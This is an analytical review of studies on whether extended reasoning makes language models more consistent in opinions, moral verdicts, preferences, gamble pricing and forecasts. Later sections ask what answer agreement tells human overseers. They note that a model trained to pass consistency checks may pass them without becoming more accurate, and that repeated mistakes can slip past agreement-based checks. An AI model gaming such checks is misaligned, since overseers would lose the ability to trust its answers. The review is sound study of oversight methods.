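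Agreement between repeats fell in nine of the ten models when they reasoned first. The average score fell from 0.92 to 0.90, and to 0.88 after reflection. Llama 3.2 3B fell furthest, from 0.92 with direct answers to 0.82 after reflection. Kour and colleagues found no consistent rise in refusals or invalid answers that could explain the decline. They suggest that reasoning exposes conflicting considerations, or that the reasoning itself varies between repeats. The second explanation needs few assumptions, because the researchers left each model's usual randomness on. A direct answer depends mainly on the choice of one letter, while a reasoned answer also depends on every random choice of words before it.

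Models' answers to different questions on the same topic became more alike when they reflected. Kour and colleagues score each of the 14 topics with two opposing sides by averaging a model's five answers to each question, then subtracting the standard deviation of those averages from 1. Compared with direct answering, reflection raised this score in nine of ten models, from an average of 0.52 to 0.56. Reasoning without reflection had less effect, raising the score in six models and lowering it in four.

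A model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect topic score, so the rise in scores might only reflect more neutral answers. Five of the nine models became more neutral, including the three whose scores rose most. But GPT-4 Turbo, Granite 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 took stronger positions after reflection, and their topic scores still rose. Neutrality therefore cannot explain every rise, although the researchers measured neutrality over all 20 topics, including some, such as sports, that have no topic score.

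Part of the rise may come from averaging the answers to each question. Suppose a model always agrees with one side on one question and with the other side on the next. Its averages are −0.5 and 0.5, and its topic score is 0.5. If it wavered evenly between the two sides on both questions, both averages would be close to 0 and its topic score would be close to 1. The models did waver more on individual questions after reflection, which could have made them look more consistent across questions.

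The reflection prompt may also have influenced the answers. In one of its two worked examples, the answer changes from a slight tax increase on high earners to a significant one. This example shows the model that reconsidering can mean taking a stronger position, and its subject is close to the survey's questions about socialism and capitalism.

Some reversals came from a new reading of the question. Llama 3.3 70B first chose to answer as a person would and reported extreme concern about AI systems using its personal data. On reflection, it reported no concern at all, on the grounds that a machine has no personal data. DeepSeek 2.5's reversal is harder to justify. It first disagreed that the main goal of a business should be to maximize profits for shareholders, then strongly agreed on reflection, citing companies' duty to their owners.

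### Moral verdicts

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* offers a better comparison, though a small one, by testing five recent models with thinking off and on. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode. The paper's main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the models always give the same verdict and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Alpha was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. But it measures agreement between models, which could all contradict themselves in the same way.

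On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, an average of 6.7 of the ten pairs of models agreed with thinking, up from 5.4. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because scenarios selected for disagreement include some accidental disagreements, which tend to disappear in a second round. On the other 79 scenarios, where all the models had agreed, agreement could only fall, and it fell on four.

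The tests that compare the same model with and without thinking are tiny. One used ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas, and without thinking the five models already gave matching answers to almost all of them. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matches to nine, and the other three did not change. A change of one pair is weak evidence of any effect.

Thinking seemed to help more when the scenario stayed much the same but the person in it changed. The paper has ten sets of three such scenarios, which vary features such as the person's nationality, age or occupation. A set counts as inconsistent if any of its verdicts differ. With thinking, the number of inconsistent sets fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, while Claude and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at one.

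Some of the differences were probably not faults, either. In one set, a parent steals food from a supermarket. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek allowed this for an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and for a working-class parent with a delayed paycheck, but not for a middle-class professional who was "simply not paying". These parents differ in need as well as class, so a model that gave all three the same verdict would score better by ignoring a morally relevant difference.

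A model may keep its verdict under one kind of change but not another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests models trained on their own moral arguments, and its title describes the result as "decisive but pliable". The paper distinguishes verdicts that stay the same when the options are swapped from verdicts that stay the same however the user tells the story.

### New reasons for the same verdict

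With each verdict, the five models named the ethical theory they had used. They chose from six labels, including utilitarian, which judges an act by its outcome, and deontological, which judges it by duties and rights. The label changed more often than the verdict in every model:

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
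| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

This looks like what the rationalization view predicts, with the verdict fixed and the argument replaceable, but much of the change in labels may have nothing to do with thinking. The label was also less stable than the verdict when the mode did not change. Across three runs in a single mode, the label varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and the mode, while the verdict varied on at most 7. Taking the most common of three answers removes only some of this variation. Claude's thinking also averaged just 33 tokens, barely enough for a sentence or two.

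Even if a model's reasons really changed, that would not prove it was rationalizing. Someone may condemn a fraud both because it does harm and because it breaks a promise. If either reason is enough, they can give the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday without misrepresenting anything. The form had room for only one label, so a model with two good reasons had to leave one out. On factual comparisons, a changed date or page count showed that something had gone wrong, but no such check exists for a choice between two sound moral reasons.

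An experimenter could test whether a model is rationalizing by removing the reason it gives. In one scenario, pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. GPT-5.5 said this was wrong because it would intentionally use an innocent person without consent. The experimenter could add that the stranger has volunteered. If the verdict changed, consent mattered. If the verdict stayed the same and the model gave another reason, the experimenter could remove that one too. A model with several sufficient reasons should change its verdict once they have all been removed, so a model that still kept its verdict would be rationalizing.

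As a cruder check, the paper counts words associated with each theory in the models' reasoning. For DeepSeek, Qwen3.5 and Gemini, the label matched the theory whose words appeared most often in 90–92% of cases. The rate was 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, but Claude's figure is based on 25 chains, since most of its reasoning contained none of the listed words. A match shows only that a model labels its argument accurately, and the argument could still have come after the decision.

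There is better evidence that the order of verdict and explanation matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four non-thinking models everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they were in the wrong. On a sample of 1,200 versions of these stories, they varied whether the verdict came before or after the explanation and where the instructions appeared. Different structured prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. The sample contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so close cases may have been more common in it than on the forum. Still, if a model's verdict had been fixed once it processed the story, these changes should have made little difference.

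Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Trivial edits changed 7.5%, which is within the models' ordinary variation between runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also studied three thinking models, and describe the gain in stability from deliberation as limited.

### Preferences that form an order

Preferences allow a stricter test than opinions, because they can contradict one another even though no single preference is wrong. They should be transitive, meaning that a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* with three military targets. Striking the first would expose civilians to a disturbing sight, striking the second would destroy an ally's tank, and striking the third would destroy a religious site. If a model judges the first strike worse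 than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, it has no ranking to act on, even if each judgment sounds sensible.

Wasson and colleagues tested five models with reasoning off. The models compared violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, which makes 21 pairs in each set. In 36 of 60 sets, the options the model favored in all 21 pairs fit a single ranking. Coin tosses would produce such a ranking in only about one set in 400. But when the researchers reversed the order of the two violations in each pair, the ranking or the pattern of failures changed in 26 of 30 cases. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would help.

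Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, provide the most informative comparison of models with thinking off and on. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. For example, if it prefers a modest improvement in health to a sum of money, it should not prefer the same sum to a larger improvement. A curve plots how often the model chooses each version, and it passes the test if that rate never falls from one step to the next.

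The table shows results with thinking off and then on. The last column is the share of curves with a statistically clear trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Better version chosen directly | Clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 95.8% → 98.5% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 98.4% → 99.2% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 99.0% → 99.4% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
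| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 98.8% → 98.2% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 97.7% → 94.2% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 98.6% → 97.5% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Five of the six models became more coherent by this measure, and the three GPT-5.4 models improved a great deal. This is hard to explain on the accuracy view, because GPT-5.4 already picked the better of two versions 99.0% of the time without thinking, which left little room for improvement. Thinking seems to have helped it apply that judgment when comparing the versions with something else.

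However, a flat curve also passes. A model that always chose the first option would pick the ladder outcome exactly half the time at every step, because Ajayi and colleagues showed each pair equally often in both orders. Thinking reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models, which suggests that more curves became flat. A flat curve can be reasonable, for example if a model would rather save a life than have any amount of money, but it provides little evidence about whether the model responds coherently to improvements.

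Flat curves cannot fully explain the result for GPT-5.4 Nano. With thinking on, 23.2% of its curves had no clear trend. Even if all of those passed, at least 35% of its curves both passed and showed a clear trend, compared with at most 25.3% without thinking. The same calculation is inconclusive for the larger GPT-5.4 models.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that thinking helped least on religion and personal freedom, where the models were already least coherent. They infer that reasoning brings out values a model already has but does not create new ones. The evidence is thin, because religion has one ladder and personal freedom has three. GPT-5.4's rise from 7% to 10% on religion means that it went from two curves to three out of 30.

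A model's preferences can be incoherent even if each chain of thought is coherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that models mix several rankings, each of them transitive. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If each chain followed one of these rankings, every chain could be coherent and the answers from separate conversations would still form a cycle. Wasson and colleagues found little sign of such mixtures in moral choices, where only 13 of their 60 sets fitted one.

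### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then set a higher selling price for the second. A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash for these preference reversals. For each of 28 pairs of gambles, the models made the choice and set each price in separate conversations, ten times each, at both their lowest and highest reasoning settings.

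Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v the probability that it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. Some of that could be chance, since the model wavers on both questions. But however one pairs the choices with the prices, at least 45% must conflict, because 80% and 35% differ by that much. The results for the main version of the questions were:

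| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All inconsistencies | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum possible conflict | 34.2% | 27.1% |

All four models became more consistent, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Total conflict fell by almost 18 points, but the minimum possible conflict fell by only 7. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from answers that varied less, and the rest from choices and prices that moved closer together. The typical human pattern still made up more than four-fifths of the remaining inconsistency.

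Splitting the ties may exaggerate that pattern. Many of the pairs had nearly equal expected payoffs (the prize multiplied by its probability). A model that calculated these might give both gambles the same price and then choose the safer one every time. It would score 50% on inconsistency, all of it in the human direction, even though it can value two gambles equally and always choose the safer one without contradicting itself. The size of this effect depends on how often the models gave equal prices, which is more likely when they calculate the expected payoffs.

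Reasoning models do seem to calculate expected payoffs when choosing between gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models three basic pairs of gambles in many forms. The choices of the leading reasoning models barely changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options or described gains as losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. The reasoning models' choices also closely matched those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Such an agent is bound to be consistent, because its rule makes one gamble the correct answer. The reasoning models' greater consistency therefore looks more like improvement on mathematics problems than like a settled taste for risk. The evidence also comes mostly from comparing different models, although Ge and colleagues found a similar difference between an open Qwen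 model and its version trained for mathematics.

When a model does not settle on a rule, reasoning can make its answers less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting four small models to explain themselves before choosing increased the size of their position bias, the tendency to favor an option for where it appears. On a scale where 0 means no bias, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen3 8B went from 0.31 to −1.14, so it began to favor the opposite position. The paper suggests that the models' reasoning may rationalize the bias. A model that calculates two expected payoffs will get the same result in either order, but one that justifies whichever option came first will change its choice when the options are swapped.

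## Do wrong answers become more consistent too?

Some questions have answers that nobody can check yet, or that only an expert could check at great expense. Someone overseeing a model on such questions can still ask the same question several times, or ask related ones, and see whether the answers agree. But agreement is good evidence of truth only if wrong answers tend to disagree. If extended reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike, the remaining mistakes will be harder to notice this way.

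In an experiment by Althoubi, thinking made wrong answers more alike across repeated runs. It also made them much rarer, and voting over several answers worked about as well as it did without thinking.

### Consistency as a substitute for checking

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this kind of supervision for models that outperform people in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. An overseer who knows nothing about football can see that a lower figure would be a mistake. A violation proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. Passing the check proves much less, because two wrong forecasts can also be consistent with each other.

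Chess engines already play far better than people, so Fluri and colleagues tested one, Leela Chess Zero. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it makes no difference to the game, but doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions.

The chess equivalent of a larger thinking budget is a longer search. Increasing Leela's search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. More search also makes Leela a stronger player, so even this improvement may come from greater accuracy. An algorithm designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A model that passes a random set of checks may therefore still have failures that more targeted testing would find.

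Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by having it write out the opposite of each forecasting question before answering both together. The number of pairs whose probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% fell from 19 to 5 out of 175. But large conflicts between forecasts for paraphrased questions rose from 13 to 18 out of 104, and violations of a rule about conditional probabilities rose from 30 to 35 out of 51. These increases are small enough to be noise, but the results don't suggest that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixes the others.

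### Forecasts by reasoning models

Consistency checks suit forecasting because the outcomes are not yet known. Testing models on past events is an imperfect alternative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcome can leak into such tests in many ways.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by how much money it would lose. They treat a model's probabilities as prices at which a trader can bet. If the prices conflict, the trader can choose bets that make a profit whatever happens, and the largest guaranteed profit is the size of the violation. For a model that gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is

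−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 100%. The researchers set their threshold for failing a check at the profit when p and q are 50% and 60%, which is about 0.01. The measure gives more weight to errors near certainty, so probabilities of 89% and 1% produce a profit almost six times as large, even though their sum is also 10 points away from 100%.

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs built from news articles. It failed the paraphrase check, which only rewords the question, about as often (56% and 53%), so its probabilities may simply have been unstable. Paleka and colleagues do not report how much o1-mini's forecasts varied when the question stayed the same. These figures also do not show whether reasoning helped, because they come from one model that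 had no version with reasoning turned off.

Would passing the checks show that a model forecasts well? Across the models tested, it depended on the check. One check requires that

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke the rule more were, if anything, better forecasters. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which fits the accuracy view.

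They then tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent, using a program that asked GPT-4o-mini a set of related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the trader's profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the negation and paraphrase checks. The researchers therefore warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to pass them without getting better at forecasting.

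*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds a small result from applying the same ten checks to Qwen3-8B before and after further reinforcement learning to forecast. The model got worse on negation but improved on most of the other checks. Its average violation fell by 75% on a check involving "and" and by a third on paraphrases. An overseer who looked only at negation would have concluded that the training made the model less coherent.

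### Measuring whether mistakes match

A model could pass many of these checks by repeating the same mistake. To find out whether thinking makes this more likely, Althoubi collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. The problems came from three mathematics tests with open answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA-Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with up to ten).

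Althoubi's "collision index" is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are the same. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six of a model's eight answers are wrong. Four of them are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. The index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 0.40. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if they were all different. Right answers do not enter into it, so a model can become more accurate without changing its index.

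The average index was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. However, only problems with at least two wrong answers have an index, so the two modes were averaged over different problems. Qwen3-8B had 117 such problems on MATH-500 with thinking off and only 25 with it on, and those 25 were presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that qualified in both modes. The index was still higher with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

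| Test | Model | All qualifying problems, off → on | Problems shared by both modes, off → on | Number shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.374 → 0.457 | 21 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.297 → 0.453 | 19 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.130 → 0.263 | 28 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.099 → 0.193 | 28 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.139 → 0.274 | 12 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | too few | 7 |
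| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.642 → 0.771 | 94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.649 → 0.746 | 77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.620 → 0.744 | 60 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.678 → 0.766 | 47 |

Most of the individual comparisons on shared problems are too small to be convincing, so the evidence comes from the overall pattern. Althoubi says that four of those nine have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, but the published intervals show only three, all on multiple-choice tests. If thinking made no difference, the chance of a rise in all ten comparisons would be about one in 1,000. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because two closely related models answered the same questions. Still, both models showed the effect on every test.

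Results from other models mostly agree. On MATH-500, two reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family had higher collision indexes than two Gemma 3 models that are not trained to reason. On the two multiple-choice tests, the order sometimes reversed. Because these are different models, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

### Did thinking create the repeated mistakes?

The collision index can rise without any wrong answer becoming more common. Suppose that with thinking off, a model gives two right answers, the same wrong answer three times and three other wrong answers once each. Its index is 6/30, or 0.20. If thinking corrects the three wrong answers that appeared once, the only wrong answers left are the three identical ones, and the index is 1. Thinking has removed careless slips but left a stable misunderstanding unchanged. Comparing the same problems in both modes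 does not rule this out, since the problem in this example would qualify in both.

The published figures fit this explanation. If we drew two wrong answers from each MATH-500 problem on which Qwen3-8B gave at least two, they would match on about 44 problems with thinking off (117 × 0.379) and about 13 with it on (25 × 0.509). The number of matches also falls in the other eight comparisons for which Althoubi gives the number of problems, though only from 88 to 77 for the 8B model on GPQA-Diamond. So matching mistakes became a larger share of a smaller total. Thinking may also have created some new matching mistakes, for example if long chains repeatedly led the model to the same tempting error, but we can't separate the two effects using only the averages.

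Althoubi offers a second, weaker piece of evidence for concentration. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B produced 522 different answers in total with thinking off and 339 with it on. But about 16% of its answers were wrong with thinking off and 4% with it on, and a model with fewer wrong answers will usually produce fewer different answers.

On multiple-choice tests, models can also agree because they favor an option for its position. Althoubi argues that this cannot explain the rise, because position bias depends on the weights and the prompt, which stayed the same. But writing a chain can change how strongly the same weights favor a position, as it did for the small models choosing between economic options. Shuffling the options between samples would show whether position bias explains the rise. It cannot explain the rise on the three mathematics tests, which have no options.

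These results also don't conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that answers vary more when a model has to keep thinking past the point where it would normally stop, because Althoubi let each chain of reasoning end on its own, within a limit of 32,768 tokens.

### Why voting did not suffer

Matching mistakes make majority voting less effective. If a model is right three times out of eight, the right answer wins the vote when the five wrong answers are all different but loses when they are all the same. We would therefore expect voting to help less with thinking on, and at first it appears to. A vote over eight answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.0 points with thinking off (from 84.4% to 89.4%), but by only 1.6 points with thinking on (from 94.8% to 96.4%).

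But with thinking on, the model had only 5.2 points left to gain. Althoubi adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement,

(A₈ − A₁) / (1 − A₁),

where A₁ is the accuracy of one answer and A₈ the accuracy of the vote. By this measure, voting captured 32% of the available improvement with thinking off and 31% with it on. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 30% and 29%. Averaged over all the reasoning and non-reasoning settings in the study, including Olmo and Gemma, both figures were about a quarter. On the other four tests combined, the reasoning models captured 16% and the others 9%, so voting worked better for the reasoning models there.

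This adjustment is also flawed, because it counts every remaining error as one that voting could correct. Voting can't select the right answer if the model never gives it. If most of the errors left after thinking are of this kind, 31% understates how well voting works on the rest.

Voting held up because thinking also reduced the share of problems where matching mistakes could change the result. They can do so only when fewer than half the answers to a problem are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of such problems fell from 37% with thinking off to 14% with it on. It fell most on competition mathematics and least on GPQA-Diamond, where the 8B model's share fell from 47% to 34%.

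Voting seems to have become less useful on problems where a minority of the answers were right. With thinking on, the vote found the right answer to 6.7% of these problems for Qwen3-8B, down from 13.0% with thinking off, and 14.9% for Qwen3-32B, down from 20.1%. We would expect this drop if matching mistakes outvoted the right answer more often, but there were too few of these problems to be sure.

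### What agreement tells an overseer

An overseer has a different problem from someone trying to raise a test score. The overseer wants to know how likely an answer is to be right given that two samples agree on it. If a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and two wrong answers match with probability c, that is

a² / [a² + (1 − a)²c].

When accuracy (a) is 70%, raising the chance that two wrong answers match (c) from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the probability that two matching answers are correct from 93% to 90%. If accuracy also rises to 80%, that probability increases to 96%. Thinking can therefore make mistakes match more often and still make agreement more trustworthy, if it improves accuracy enough. On questions where mistakes match more often but accuracy does not improve, agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

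The formula's estimates are too optimistic for hard questions because it treats all questions as equally difficult. A model may give the same answer every time because it can solve an easy question, or because it repeats the same mistake on a hard one. Althoubi cites a finding by Ding (2026) that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' coursework without a record of the exact model versions, but a model can clearly repeat the same wrong answer quite often.

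Althoubi also measured how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a right answer has more agreement than a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, this probability fell from 0.852 with thinking off to 0.723 with it on for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.868 to 0.771 for Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, it barely changed in either model. With thinking on, agreement would therefore be a worse guide to which MMLU-Pro answers to check by hand, though there would be fewer wrong answers to find.

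### Can anything expose a repeated mistake?

Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes toward answers the model seemed more confident in, using signals such as token probabilities, chain length and the number of hedging words. None significantly beat plain majority voting in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test, after correction for multiple comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases, so any benefit was tiny.

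Thinking may also change how a model's confidence relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is right from six signals. In Qwen3-8B, a higher probability on the answer tokens raised the predicted chance of a right answer with thinking off, but lowered it with thinking on. Althoubi suggests that by the time a thinking model writes its answer, its reasoning has already settled on that answer, so the probability reflects commitment rather than correctness. This fits the idea that a chain of reasoning can build support for an early guess. The evidence is limited because the effect did not reverse in Qwen3-32B. The formula also included agreement between samples, so the result shows only what the probability adds once agreement and the other signals are known.

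Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, look for a better signal in the chain itself. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and have the model rewrite the rest. If the model reaches the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If the answers differ, each gets a smaller vote, which is an eighth of a vote in the strictest version.

The method works because models repeat right answers more often than wrong ones. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempted a set of olympiad science problems again, it repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. All five reasoning models repeated right answers more often on all four tests, although the gap for one small model on the science problems was only 45.0% to 37.5%.

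This can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability a. Let r be the probability that a right answer returns and w the probability that a wrong one does. Pairs that disagree give equal votes to both answers and cancel out. With enough samples, the right answer therefore wins if

a·r > (1 − a)·w, or a > w / (r + w).

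With the science figures, the right answer would win whenever the model gave it more than about 25% of the time, while a plain vote needs more than 50%. Real problems usually have more than two possible answers and the rates differ between problems, so this only illustrates the principle. In practice, the method got almost all of plain voting's benefit with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

Prefix consistency may therefore do better than the confidence signals that Althoubi tried, but it is less certain to help with matching mistakes. A common answer tends to return more often than a rare one, wherever the chain is cut. If a problem's wrong answers are mostly scattered, each is rare, which may partly explain why they return less often. Iwase and colleagues do show that right answers return more often even on problems that the models usually get wrong. A stricter test would compare the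 right answer with the most common wrong answer to the same problem.

The result also depends on where the chain is cut. If a model misreads a problem in its first line, the first 75% of the chain contains the misreading and everything built on it, so a new ending will probably reach the same wrong answer. For example, when gpt-oss-20b's reasoning led it to mistakenly date a fellowship to 2005, a new ending written after three-quarters of the chain would probably have given 2005 again. Cutting earlier would give the model more chance to correct the error, but the new answer would then be closer to one sampled from scratch.

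### Repeated answers and linked questions

Althoubi's experiment tested agreement among answers to one question in one wording. It did not test whether answers to logically linked questions agree, and a model can be consistent on each question while contradicting itself across them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, usually answered No to each of the two salt-flat questions. An overseer who asked only one of them many times might trust the majority answer, but asking both would show that one of the two majority answers must be wrong.

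A linked question can thus expose a repeated mistake that voting would confirm, but only if the mistake depends on the question's wording. For example, a model may misread a phrase in a mathematics problem. A mistake that comes from a false belief is worse for an overseer because it can pass every consistency check.

Nobody has yet shown whether the wrong answers that remain after extended reasoning are consistent with one another. Faghih and colleagues compared answers to paraphrased questions with thinking on and off, but they counted two different wrong answers as agreement, so their results cannot show whether a model repeated the same mistake when a question was reworded. Asking linked questions about mistakes that a thinking model makes reliably would give better evidence.
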